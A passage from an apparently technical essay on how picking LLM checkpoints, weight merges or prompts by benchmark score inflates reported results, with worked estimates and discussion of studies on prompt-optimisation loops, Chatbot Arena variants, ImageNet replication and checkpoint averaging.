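Choosing by score is therefore worthwhile whenever the candidates really differ. In the example, it finds a checkpoint half a point better than average, with no work beyond the evaluation. Reporting the whole 1.62 points as a gain would be a mistake.

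A team can estimate s from the spread of its own scores. The variance of 20 scores on the same items is about s² + e², so subtracting e² leaves about s². The subtraction should include only the error specific to each candidate. In their pilot estimates, Hu and Tang also subtracted the variance of an error shared by all candidates. They later noted that this removes too much, because a shared error doesn't spread the scores apart. They also found that the bell-curve version of h² was too optimistic when a few candidates were far worse than the rest. One broken checkpoint can make s look large even when the leading candidates are nearly equal.

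### Why similar candidates inflate less

One candidate can outscore another by luck only on items where their answers differ, so the number of candidates alone is a poor guide to inflation. The table shows how much the top score overstates accuracy when 20 candidates are equally good, with 70% accuracy on 1,000 items.

| Candidates | Discordant items per pair | e (points) | Overstatement (points) |
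|---|---|---|---|
| Models whose mistakes are unrelated | 42% | 1.45 | 2.71 |
| Typical different language models | 21% | 1.02 | 1.91 |
| Checkpoints in the example | 10% | 0.71 | 1.32 |
| Merges of the same checkpoints | 4% | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Nearly identical merges | 1% | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The figure for different language models follows from a rule of thumb in Wang's paper. On many benchmarks, the variance of the per-item difference between two models is about p(1 − p), where p is their accuracy. The two figures for merges are illustrative.

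Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found the same kind of overlap in image recognition. They compared 66 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected from their accuracies if their mistakes were independent. They proved that such similarity limits how misleading test scores can be. If two models nearly always agree, luck can hardly have raised one's score while lowering the other's. By taking the similarity into account, they could guarantee reliable scores for about four times as many models.

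Merges of the same checkpoints should be more alike than the checkpoints themselves, because they share source weights and averaging makes their answers more stable. In a 13-billion-parameter run, Nishida and colleagues found that answers to individual questions fluctuated less between successive merges than between successive checkpoints, and less still when each merge covered more checkpoints. At 4% discordance, a team would have to compare nearly 400 equally good merges to inflate the top score as much as comparing 20 checkpoints at 10% would. The 100 values of λ that Liu and colleagues tried on a single pair of checkpoints therefore inflate the top score much less than 100 separate checkpoints would.

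The choice isn't necessarily more informative when inflation is lower. Near-identical merges also have nearly identical true quality, so s shrinks along with e. If s shrinks faster than e, luck makes up a larger share of the winner's lead, even though the lead is small.

### How merges inherit luck

When a team picks several checkpoints to merge, luck also inflates the scores just behind the winner's. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) shows that sorting equally good models by score biases the score at every position, with scores near the top too high and scores near the bottom too low. For the 20 equal checkpoints in the example, the top five scores are too high by 1.32, 1.00, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.53 points, an average of 0.86.

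Averaging the five does not cancel out this inflation. Their errors all tend to be upward, because upward errors helped put these checkpoints in the top five, whereas the errors of five randomly chosen checkpoints would partly offset one another.

A merge averages weights rather than answers, though, so it won't repeat every lucky answer. Where a checkpoint scored the right option only slightly above a wrong one by chance, the merge may choose either. This example assumes, without measurement, that half of the luck survives, which adds 0.43 points to the score of every merge.

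The team now scores ten merges on the same 1,000 items and keeps the best. If any two merges disagree on 4% of the items, e is 0.45 points and κ_10 is 1.54, so choosing among the merges adds 0.69 points. Together with the checkpoints' luck that survived the averaging, this makes the published score about 1.1 points too high. The excess would range from 0.7 points if none of that luck survived to 1.5 points if all of it did.

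Combining selected models can, in principle, inflate a score more than picking the best one does. Mania and colleagues note that selectively combining k models after looking at their scores can bias the result on a test of n examples by as much as √(k/n), in order of magnitude, which grows much faster with k than the overstatement from picking the best. In a vote, for instance, many small lucky advantages on the same test can add up to a large one. This is a worst case constructed for a proof, and near-identical checkpoints are far from it, but it means that the inherited share can in principle exceed 100%.

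A fixed-rule merge, such as an equal average of the last five checkpoints, would avoid both kinds of selection in the example. Its score can still mislead if the team publishes the merge only when it beats a chosen checkpoint. Suppose the merge is truly 1 point worse than the checkpoint, and the measured difference has a standard deviation of 1 point. The merge will score higher about one time in six. In those cases, according to a calculation in Hu and Tang's paper, its measured advantage is too high by 1.53 points on average, so it appears about half a point better.

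Any luck in the score of the checkpoint that Droste and colleagues had already selected made it harder for a merge to win, while taking the best of 22 merges made it easier. These two biases may have partly cancelled, but the scores alone don't show which was larger. The top-ranked merge was an equal average of all 13 checkpoints in the final annealing window, so little of its score could have come from picking checkpoints that had scored well by luck.

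### What a suite average does

Luck affects a suite average less than a single benchmark score. If a suite contains twelve benchmarks like the one in the example, and a checkpoint's own errors on them are independent, e falls from 0.71 to 0.71/√12, or 0.20 points. Picking the best of 20 equally good checkpoints then inflates the average by only 0.38 points.

A single short benchmark can undo most of this. If one of the twelve is replaced with a 30-item test, about the size of one year's AIME (an American mathematics competition), and 20% of its items are discordant, then e on that test alone is √(0.2/60), or 5.8 points. The test contributes a twelfth of that, 0.48 points, to the e of the average, compared with 0.20 from the other eleven benchmarks combined. Together they give an e of 0.52.

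| Selection set | e of the score (points) | Overstatement for the best of 20 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark of 1,000 items | 0.71 | 1.32 |
| Twelve such benchmarks, equally weighted | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Eleven such benchmarks and one of 30 items, equally weighted | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| The same twelve, with every item weighted equally | 0.21 | 0.40 |

The inflation is also uneven across benchmarks. In the suite with the short test, the winner's score is too high by about 10 points, or three questions, on those 30 items, but by only 0.15 points on each of the other benchmarks. In effect, the team has chosen the checkpoint that did best on 30 questions. A lead that comes mostly from the suite's shortest benchmark is therefore a warning sign.

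These figures for the short test are probably somewhat high. The formula assumes errors follow a bell curve, but with only a few right-or-wrong items, extremely lucky scores are rarer than a bell curve predicts. In simulations by Viakhirev and colleagues, the actual overstatement was typically 60% of the bell-curve prediction when the total budget was 16 items, and 96% when it was 1,024. The formula was furthest off when accuracy was close to 100%, because such scores have little room to rise.

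Weighting every item equally almost removes the problem in this example, but a benchmark with 10,000 items would then dominate one with 1,000, whatever abilities the team cares about. Dropping noisy parts of the suite can also work, even though it leaves fewer items. Heineman and colleagues ranked the subjects in MMLU by the ratio of the spread in scores across models to the fluctuation between late checkpoints. The top 16 subjects together had a higher ratio than the full test and predicted the ranking of larger models more accurately. Half of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions were faulty were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

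Scoring checkpoints by bits per byte instead of accuracy can also help. When Heineman and colleagues made this change, the ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP. A higher ratio means a larger h² and less luck in the winner's lead. They compared models trained on different data, which differ more than checkpoints of one run do, so a team choosing among late checkpoints will probably see a smaller improvement.

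## How large the inflation has been in practice

For 20 equally good checkpoints scored on 1,000 items, the formula predicts that the winner's score will be about 1.3 points too high. Teams that merge checkpoints rarely report checking this by scoring the winner again on items that weren't used to choose it. The best measurements come from related problems where people or programs chose instructions, trained systems or image classifiers by score.

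### Loops that keep an instruction if it scores better

Hu and Tang made the most careful of these measurements, using language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model receives its current instruction and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The procedure scores these versions on a selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. Each run repeats this for 20 rounds on the same selection items, so it compares up to 80 candidates.

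The main experiment used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three tasks: TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K. The researchers scored the final instructions on 600 items that the loops never used for selection. They pre-registered the design and five hypotheses before the first run, and ran each setting with eight random seeds. The wrong answers shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring.

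The table gives the results for the simplest rule, which the researchers call greedy acceptance: keep the new instruction whenever it scores higher.

| Model and task | Inflation, 16 items (points) | 64 items | 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items (points) | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
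| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, the reported improvement averaged 12.5 points in the loops with 16 items, while held-out accuracy fell slightly. On TREC, the improvement was real, and a larger selection set also led to better instructions.

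The inflation grew over a run. With 16 items, it averaged 7.6 points across the four settings in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in the second half, measured relative to the starting instruction.

Hu and Tang tried three stricter acceptance rules, and none beat greedy acceptance in held-out accuracy over whole runs. The rules were a significance test, a rule that chose on half of the items and confirmed on the other half, and a Bayesian threshold calibrated on pilot runs. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance and the confirmation rule 1.6 points behind, with standard errors of 1.1 and 1.2 points. The significance test ended 7.4 and 12.3 points behind on TREC because it almost never accepted a change. It accepted three in 32 runs across all the settings. With so few items, a rule strict enough to reject chance gains also rejects most real improvements.

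### How far the loops resemble checkpoint selection

These loops select instructions rather than weights, but the noise is similar. Two versions of an instruction typically gave different results on about 3% to 20% of items, a range that includes the 10% assumed for late checkpoints. The main difference is the number of items. If inflation keeps shrinking with the square root of that number, a 1,000-item benchmark would have about half the inflation of a 256-item set, or roughly 0.7 to 2.5 points. This extrapolation is consistent with the 1.3 points the formula gives.

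The rewrites also varied more in quality than late checkpoints and their merges, which are usually close. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting, and some were far worse. And the loops started from instructions that were easy to improve, such as "Classify the question.", whereas a late checkpoint leaves much less room for improvement.

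In a follow-up experiment closer to that situation, Hu and Tang restarted the loop from an already competent instruction, using a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. In the four planned runs with 16 items, the reported gains averaged 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 items, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the held-out gains were 4.3 and 1.8. When there is little left to improve, nearly all of a gain measured on a small set can be luck.

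The same thing happened with two published tools for optimising instructions. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of candidates and searches among them by Bayesian optimisation, much as Liu and colleagues searched for the best weighting of two checkpoints. On Banking77 with 16 validation items, its scores implied a gain of 5 points, but the instructions it returned were 1.6 points worse than the starting one. GEPA started from its own best program, and its internal validation scores showed gains of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points respectively. The paper that introduced GEPA reports results on separate test sets instead.

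Scoring the starting instruction and the current one on 64 unused items removed the bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the budget of a 16-item loop. The remaining error is still about as large as the average real gain in those runs, so 64 items are enough to detect a badly inflated score but not to confirm a small improvement.

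### A different set of checkpoints for every domain

*DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that involved actual checkpoints. Contestants built systems to answer questions about photographs, many taken with cameras mounted on glasses. A correct answer earned a point, a wrong one lost a point, and "I don't know" scored zero. Training models to refuse at the right times was unstable, so the team collected checkpoints from many training runs and recorded their answers on a validation set.

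It then searched for the best way to combine them. One method used the best checkpoint for each domain, such as plants, vehicles or food. Another tried different subsets of checkpoints and took the answer that most checkpoints in a subset gave. The most elaborate method searched for the best subset separately for each domain. Even ten checkpoints would give 1,023 possible subsets per domain.

These searches produced huge improvements on the team's own data, but the improvements turned out to be "heavily overfitting" when the contest scored the system. The team saw less overfitting when it selected less, so it submitted a simpler combination. It still won the contest's grand prize for first-person images, and it credits combining checkpoints with a considerable part of its final score.

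Choosing a separate checkpoint for each domain inflates the score more than choosing one for the whole validation set, because each choice depends on fewer items. Suppose a set of 1,000 items is divided equally among eight domains, and a team has 20 equally good checkpoints that disagree on 10% of items. Choosing one checkpoint for the whole set inflates its score by 1.3 points. In a single domain of 125 items, a checkpoint's own error and the resulting inflation are both √8 times as large, so choosing separately in all eight domains inflates the overall score by 3.7 points.

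Xia and colleagues don't report the size of the gap between their local and contest scores, and overfitting may not explain all of it. They had to build a substitute for the contest's automatic judge, and some of their strategies ran into time limits. They also combined the checkpoints' answers, not their weights. Merging carries the greatest risk of overfitting when a team chooses models separately for each category of a benchmark, as the Soup of Category Experts does.

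### One merge at 12 out of 50 and its neighbour at 5

*VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents can improve another AI system, provides a small example with merged weights. An agent receives a model with 9 billion parameters, training data, eight GPUs and 16 to 24 hours to raise the model's performance. It can score its attempts on validation tasks as often as time allows, but the final score comes from hidden test tasks.

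In one run, an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained two models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, then tried merging them.

| Model | Validation tasks solved (of 50) |
|---|---|
| First trained model | 10 |
| Second trained model | 10 |
| Merge, 25% first and 75% second | 12 |
| Equal average of the first model and two checkpoints from the second training run | 10 |
| Merge, 30% first and 70% second | 5 |

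The agent selected the merge that solved 12 tasks. The two merges' recipes differ by only five percentage points in each weight, so it would be surprising if one were really more than twice as good as the other.

At a success rate of 20%, the standard error on 50 tasks is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points, which is 2.8 tasks. If five equally good models had independent errors of this size, the best would beat the worst by an average of 2 × 1.16 × 2.8, or about 6.5 tasks. The actual gap was seven tasks. The calculation somewhat overstates the role of chance, because all the models attempted the same tasks. But the benchmark ran each task only once, with quite random sampling, which adds noise.

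The results are therefore weak evidence that the winning merge was better than its ingredients, or that the 30:70 merge was worse. Reliably detecting such small differences takes far more tasks. If two models disagree on 20% of tasks, it takes about 500 tasks for a real difference of four points to be twice its standard error.

The selected system solved 24% of the validation tasks and 13.5% of the hidden test tasks. The untrained starting system solved 8.9% of the test tasks. The validation and test tasks came from different benchmarks, so the fall from 24% to 13.5% does not measure inflation.

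The software engineering part of the study offers a cleaner comparison. Peng and colleagues randomly divided the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real programming faults, into 150 for validation and 350 for testing. In all five runs that scored the chosen system on the full validation set, that system scored 6 to 12 points higher on the test set than on the validation set. The validation problems were evidently harder, which lowered every system's validation score. By the formula, choosing the best of four equally good systems that disagree on 20% of 150 problems would inflate the score by about 2.7 points. The chance difference in difficulty between the two sets was large enough to hide inflation of that size, so a test score above the validation score does not show that selection caused no inflation.

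### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The best-known dispute about publishing only the best of many scores concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by researchers from Cohere (which enters models on the site) and several other institutions, found that some companies could test many private variants and publish the rating of only one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

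The researchers also tested the effect directly. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. In a simulation, the best rating rose steadily with the number of variants. The paper gives the rise as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. These figures can't both be right, since the expected maximum grows with the number of variants.

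The site's operators disputed the size of the effect. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the simulated gain depended on a spread of ratings that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In the operators' simulation, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes raised the best rating by about 11 points, enough to make one of two equally good models appear to win 51.6% of the votes instead of 50%. The operators also pointed out that the 17-point difference between the two identical submissions was within the expected noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the researchers' simulation did not separate finding a variant that is really better, which a good benchmark should help with, from picking one that was lucky.

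The operators are right about that distinction, and the 100-point figure looks far too high as an estimate of luck, but the effect of luck need not be negligible. The intervals for the identical submissions extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that standard error, the highest score among 27 equally good variants would be about 22 points too high on average. That is more than the gap between the identical submissions, which had four other models ranked between them.

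Chatbot Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so a lucky rating drifts back towards the model's true level. LMArena relies on this in its defence, and it promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants, it would mark ratings as provisional until enough new votes had come in. A fixed benchmark doesn't correct for luck in this way, because a merge that was lucky on 1,000 questions will look just as good when someone scores it on them again.

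### Three studies that found little overfitting

In 2019, several studies looked for overfitting to test data that people had reused for years, and mostly did not find it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller images, following the original collection and labelling procedures as closely as they could. The new sets contained 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

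Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Later models lost less than early ones, even though their developers had had more opportunity to tune to the old tests. This is evidence against a decade of such tuning as the cause of the drops. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, and the models' ranking hardly changed.

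Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that overfitting from reusing the test set was an unlikely explanation. When they kept only the easiest of the new images they had collected, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

The second study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, 2019), covered 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. After each submission, contestants see their score on one part of the hidden data, but the final ranking depends on another part that stays private. The study compared the rankings on the two parts and found little evidence of substantial overfitting across many kinds of data and models.

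There were exceptions, and one resembles a searched merge. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Higgs boson detection contest with nearly 2,000 participants. The team that led the public ranking fell to eighth place in the final one. It had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, which produced a sharp peak on the public data that did not appear on the private data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows other contests with large gaps between public and private scores, but it selected them for the size of the gap, so they do not indicate how common the problem is.

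The third study, by Mania and colleagues, attributed such results to the similarity between models. Besides the ImageNet models, they examined a set closer to checkpoint selection. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 models with randomly chosen settings and saved ten checkpoints from each. The 1,235 checkpoints with at least 50% accuracy agreed with one another far more than they would have if their mistakes were independent.

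### Why image tests were safer than small reasoning tests

The similarity of the models limited the inflation, and so did the size of the ImageNet test, which had 50,000 images. Two models disagreed on about 15% of them, so the part of each model's sampling error that the other didn't share was only 0.12 points. The highest score among 1,000 equally good models would be only 0.4 points too high, which is too little to notice in a drop of 11 points. The ImageNet result therefore matches the formula and is consistent with the large inflation that Hu and Tang measured on 16 items.

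How closely scores match true accuracy depends heavily on the size of the test set. With 50,000 images, Mania and colleagues could guarantee with 95% probability that the scores of 257,397 models would all be within one point of their true accuracy, before accounting for similarity between models. With 1,000 items and the same accuracy, the standard error of a single score is 1.4 points, so even one model chosen in advance would miss its true accuracy by more than a point nearly half the time.

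Many reasoning tests are smaller still. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) discusses the ARC Prize, a contest based on abstract puzzles. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and acknowledged a risk of overfitting even though contestants never saw the tasks. If models disagree at the same rate, luck has about 22 times (√500) as much effect on 100 tasks as on 50,000.

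The models in the image studies also differed widely in actual quality, which limited the inflation. Their accuracy on the original ImageNet test ranged from 21% to 83%, so luck had little influence on which model scored highest. Late checkpoints and their merges don't differ this widely, so luck has more influence on which one scores highest.

The similarity argument applies to merges, but it assumes that a model gives the same answer each time, which is less true of long reasoning than of image labels. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, the same model with the same instruction gave different results on up to 9.8% of the GSM8K items from one run to another. The model always picked its most probable next word rather than sampling at random, but small numerical differences, which depend on the other requests a server is processing, still changed some answers. Two identical merges scored in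 separate runs could therefore disagree about as often as the two late checkpoints in the earlier example.

Agents that take many steps can vary even more. In one comparison by Peng and colleagues, the same weights solved 52 of 150 programming problems before a change to the instructions and 52 after it. Only 37 problems were solved in both runs, so the runs disagreed on 30 problems, or 20%, despite their equal scores.

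Models found by automatic search can still be similar enough to limit the inflation. Mania and colleagues also ran an automatic search for higher-scoring network designs, and 20 randomly selected designs agreed on an average of 97.5% of CIFAR-10 images. Because the models were nearly 97% accurate, they would have agreed on about 94% even if their mistakes were independent. If merges agreed as closely as those designs on 1,000 items, the best score among 100 equally good merges would still be about 0.9 points too high. That is more than the gains of 0.40 and 0.44 points reported for searched merges by Yu and Choi and by Liu and colleagues.

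## What weight averaging gains without selection

Averaging weights can improve a model even where luck could explain all of a searched merge's reported gain, and a team can get that improvement without looking at benchmark scores. The size of the improvement depends mostly on how far the learning rate has fallen when the team merges.

### Why an average can beat its ingredients

Late in training, checkpoints lie near the bottom of the same valley in the loss. Close to the bottom, the loss is roughly quadratic:

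L(θ) ≈ L* + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

Here θ* is the best set of weights nearby and L* is its loss. The matrix H holds the curvatures, so moving away from θ* in a steep direction raises the loss more than moving equally far in a flat one. A checkpoint twice as far from θ* in the same direction has four times the excess loss.

Where a checkpoint lands is partly random. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, use a standard identity to split its expected excess loss into two terms:

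expected excess loss = ½ ‖E[θ] − θ*‖²_H + ½ tr(H Cov(θ))

The first term, the bias, depends on how far the checkpoints' average position is from the bottom (‖·‖_H is distance weighted by curvature). The second, the variance, depends on how widely the checkpoints scatter around that average. If one checkpoint sits up the left wall and another up the right, their average is closer to the bottom than either, but averaging can't remove an error that all the checkpoints share.

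Some errors are shared within a run but not between runs. A particular data order, for instance, may push every checkpoint of a run in the same direction. The formula for an equal average of K checkpoints from each of N runs therefore has three terms:

expected excess loss = B + V_intra / (N × K_eff) + V_inter / N

B is the bias, V_intra the scatter within a run and V_inter the scatter between runs. K_eff is the number of independent checkpoints equivalent to the K actual ones. If every pair of checkpoints shares a fraction r of their within-run error, K_eff is K / (1 + (K − 1)r). With r = 0.5, ten checkpoints are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones, so saving checkpoints more often soon stops helping.

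The table uses invented values for the bias (0.010), the within-run variance (0.060) and the between-run variance (0.030), and assumes that errors are independent within each run.

| Model | Bias | Within-run part | Between-run part | Expected excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.100 |
| Average of 4 from one run | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.055 |
| Average of 40 from one run | 0.010 | 0.0015 | 0.030 | 0.0415 |
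| Average of 1 from each of three runs | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Average of 4 from each of three runs | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.025 |

Averaging four checkpoints gives most of the gain available from averaging within a single run. Averaging 40 might do worse than averaging four, because the longer window includes earlier, less trained checkpoints, which increases the bias.

By the same arithmetic, averaging helps less after annealing, because annealing has already removed most of the within-run variance. Suppose the falling learning rate cuts that variance from 0.060 to 0.005. A single checkpoint then has an expected excess of 0.045, and an average of four has 0.041. The gain from averaging is 0.004, down from 0.045 before annealing.

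The formula has no term for choosing checkpoints by score. Selection can lower the expected loss if it finds checkpoints that really are closer to the bottom, but the cancellation works for any late checkpoints whose errors differ. However, the theory is about loss, and Huang and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly imply anything about the order of benchmark accuracies. Evidence about that order has to come from experiments.

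### Large gains at a constant learning rate

*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* reports the broadest set of experiments. ByteDance's team merged checkpoints from conventional models with 411 million to 70 billion parameters. It also merged checkpoints from mixture-of-experts models with up to 200 billion parameters, only some of which are used for each token. For the better-trained models, the team usually averaged ten checkpoints equally, all from the constant-learning-rate phase of training.

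| Model | Benchmark | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, 13 billion | HumanEval | 31.1 | 36.6 |
| Mixture of experts, 100 billion | HumanEval | 54.3 | 61.6 |
| Conventional, 70 billion | HumanEval | 50.6 | 57.9 |
| Conventional, 70 billion | GSM8K | 85.9 | 91.3 |

The HumanEval gains are weaker evidence than their size suggests. The test has only 164 problems, so a gain of 7.3 points is 12 problems. If the two models disagree on 20% of the problems, the difference has a standard deviation of 3.5 points from chance alone. The 5.4-point gain on GSM8K is stronger evidence because that test has 1,319 problems. If the models disagree on 10% of them, the standard deviation is 0.9 points, and the gain is about six times that. The improvements also recurred across model sizes, though they were smaller on benchmarks where the large models were already close to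 their ceiling.

ByteDance's team tuned its recipe on the 13-billion-parameter model, trying intervals of 4, 8, 16 and 32 billion tokens between checkpoints and averages of 3, 6, 10 and 15 checkpoints. By the end of training, the average of three scored nearly a point below the average of 15, as expected if averaging cancels independent errors. The best interval grew with model size, from about 4 billion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model to about 80 billion for a 100-billion-parameter one. Choosing among a handful of recipes inflates scores a little, but by far less than five points on GSM8K.

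The team then tested whether averaging could replace annealing. It split the 13-billion-parameter run in two after 1.4 trillion tokens and trained each branch on another 250 billion, one at a constant learning rate and the other at a falling one. Early on, merges from the constant-rate branch clearly beat the annealed model, and later they performed about as well. When the ByteDance team merged checkpoints during annealing, merges from early in the decay were already comparable to the final annealed model.

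Merging and annealing give much of the same benefit in different ways. When a merge is reported to beat a constant-learning-rate checkpoint by several points, the comparison is therefore with a model that hardly anyone would release.

The advantage may also fade with more training. When the researchers continued training from merged weights, the loss was slightly lower at first than when they started from unmerged weights, but the two losses later converged. In one fine-tuning experiment, starting from merged weights raised several scores by about two points, but the researchers could not reproduce gains of that size with other models.

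### NVIDIA's best of three windows

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a 120-billion-parameter model, follows one run from the constant-rate phase to the end of annealing. After a short warmup, the learning rate stayed constant until 20 trillion tokens, then fell over the last 5 trillion. NVIDIA saved a checkpoint about every 25 billion tokens. At each point, it merged the checkpoints from the preceding 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens (roughly 5, 10 and 20 checkpoints), using weights designed to imitate learning-rate decay. It scored all three merges on 12 benchmarks and reported the best.

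During the constant-rate phase, the best merge consistently scored 2 to 4 points higher than the latest checkpoint on the plain average of the 12 benchmarks. This comparison is biased towards the merges because each of their plotted scores is the highest of three.

Among three equally good candidates, the highest score is too high by an average of 0.85e, where e is the standard deviation of the chance error in each candidate's score. Four of the 12 benchmarks are short programming tests (HumanEval, MBPP and a stricter version of each). For a deliberately pessimistic estimate, suppose these four have 164 problems each, the other eight have 1,000 items each, and any two merges disagree on 10% of all items. Suppose also that a lucky answer on HumanEval or MBPP always counts again on the stricter version. Then e is 0.44 points for the suite average, and picking the highest of three scores adds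 an average of 0.38 points.

The real figure is probably lower, because the three windows overlap, which makes the merges similar. At 4% disagreement, the choice adds 0.24 points. Even after subtracting the pessimistic figure, at least 1.6 points of the mid-run gain remain. Chance variation in the latest checkpoint's score can't explain the rest either, since it would lower the score as often as raise it, and the gap persisted from one checkpoint to the next.

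The gap then narrowed during the decay, and by the end the two curves mostly overlapped. The merges still benefited from a best-of-three choice, so equal scores leave little room for a real advantage, and the merge could be very slightly worse.

The gain from merging seems to depend on the length of the decay. On a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, NVIDIA found that merges could beat a checkpoint trained with a short decay of about 500 billion tokens, but showed no improvement when the decay was 1 or 1.5 trillion tokens. NVIDIA tried only one weighting formula and one checkpoint spacing, so another recipe might do better after a long decay.

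NVIDIA nevertheless used a 500-billion-token merge as its final base model. The results don't suggest that this was a mistake, but they don't show that it raised the scores either. Merging was more clearly useful during the run, when it let the team estimate the annealed model's quality without a separate decay run. *Nemotron 3 Super* estimates that this could save about 4 trillion tokens of training, or 16% of the pre-training compute.

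### Soofi S: 22 merges against a selected checkpoint

If annealing leaves little for averaging to remove, merges of annealed checkpoints should score about the same as the checkpoints themselves. This is roughly what happened with Soofi S. The 22 merges came from the end of the main learning-rate decay, the long stage at a constant low rate that followed, and a short final decay to zero. Droste and colleagues compared them with the checkpoint they had already selected, the last one of the constant low-rate stage.

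They ranked the candidates by accuracy and by bits per byte, each in English and German, then averaged the four ranks. They left out one merge with incomplete results. The table shows four of the candidates.

| Candidate | English accuracy | German accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average of 13 checkpoints from the final decay | 77.28 | 80.34 | 3.00 |
| Average of 16 checkpoints from the incumbent's stage, weighted heavily towards the newest | 77.37 | 80.27 | 6.75 |
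| Equal average of three checkpoints picked by score | 77.29 | 80.24 | 7.50 |
| Incumbent | 77.39 | 80.10 | 9.25 |

Seven merges had a better average rank than the incumbent. All seven beat it on both German measures but did worse on both English ones, so the team kept the incumbent.

Small gains in this comparison are hard to interpret for two reasons. The best-ranked merge came from a later stage than the incumbent, so its German gain may be partly due to the extra training rather than to averaging. The incumbent had also been selected partly using the same benchmark software and tasks.

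An incumbent chosen in this way is hard to beat on the items used to choose it. Suppose it was the best of ten equally good checkpoints on a suite of twelve 1,000-item benchmarks, where e is 0.20 points. Its score would be too high by 0.31 points on average. A merge that was truly 0.3 points better would then look no better on those items, and its lead would appear only on new ones.

On the same suite, with 4% disagreement between merges, the highest score among 22 equally good merges would be about 0.25 points too high, which would nearly cancel the incumbent's overestimate of 0.31 points. The incumbent's overestimate may have been smaller than in this example, because the last checkpoint of a stage is an obvious choice even without scores.

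The cleanest comparison is between the incumbent and averages of checkpoints from its own stage. The average weighted towards the newest checkpoints scored 0.02 points lower than the incumbent in English and 0.17 higher in German. An equal average of all 16 checkpoints from that stage did not rank above the incumbent. Keeping the single checkpoint was reasonable on this evidence, because averaging offered at most a few tenths of a point and the scores were not enough to establish that this gain was real.

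### Averaging several runs

Averaging within one run can't remove the between-run part of the error. Huang and colleagues tried to reduce it by starting several runs from one checkpoint of Ling-3.0-Tiny, a mixture-of-experts model with 7.9 billion parameters that had already been trained on 30 trillion tokens. Their main experiment used three runs of up to 600 billion tokens each. One used the default settings, one used a different data order, and one used a lower learning rate and a smaller batch size. The learning rate stayed constant after warmup in all three.

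The researchers ranked the checkpoints in each of three runs, averaged the best four from each run, and then averaged the three results. They define the method as ranking checkpoints by validation loss, but their published results use validation accuracy. They also used that accuracy to choose the reported number of checkpoints. In an appendix, they write that the selection signal and the reported score "are not fully independent" because they used one validation signal both to rank the checkpoints and to choose the reported setting. The same appendix still contains a reminder to specify which data the team held out for selection.

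The paper includes merges made with less selection, so we can roughly estimate how much using the scores to select checkpoints added. All figures are averages over a suite of 41 benchmark configurations.

| Model | Overall average |
|---|---|
| Single checkpoint at 600 billion tokens, from a fitted curve | 66.92 |
| Last four checkpoints of each run | 68.35 |
| Best merge within a single run (12 checkpoints) | 68.55 |
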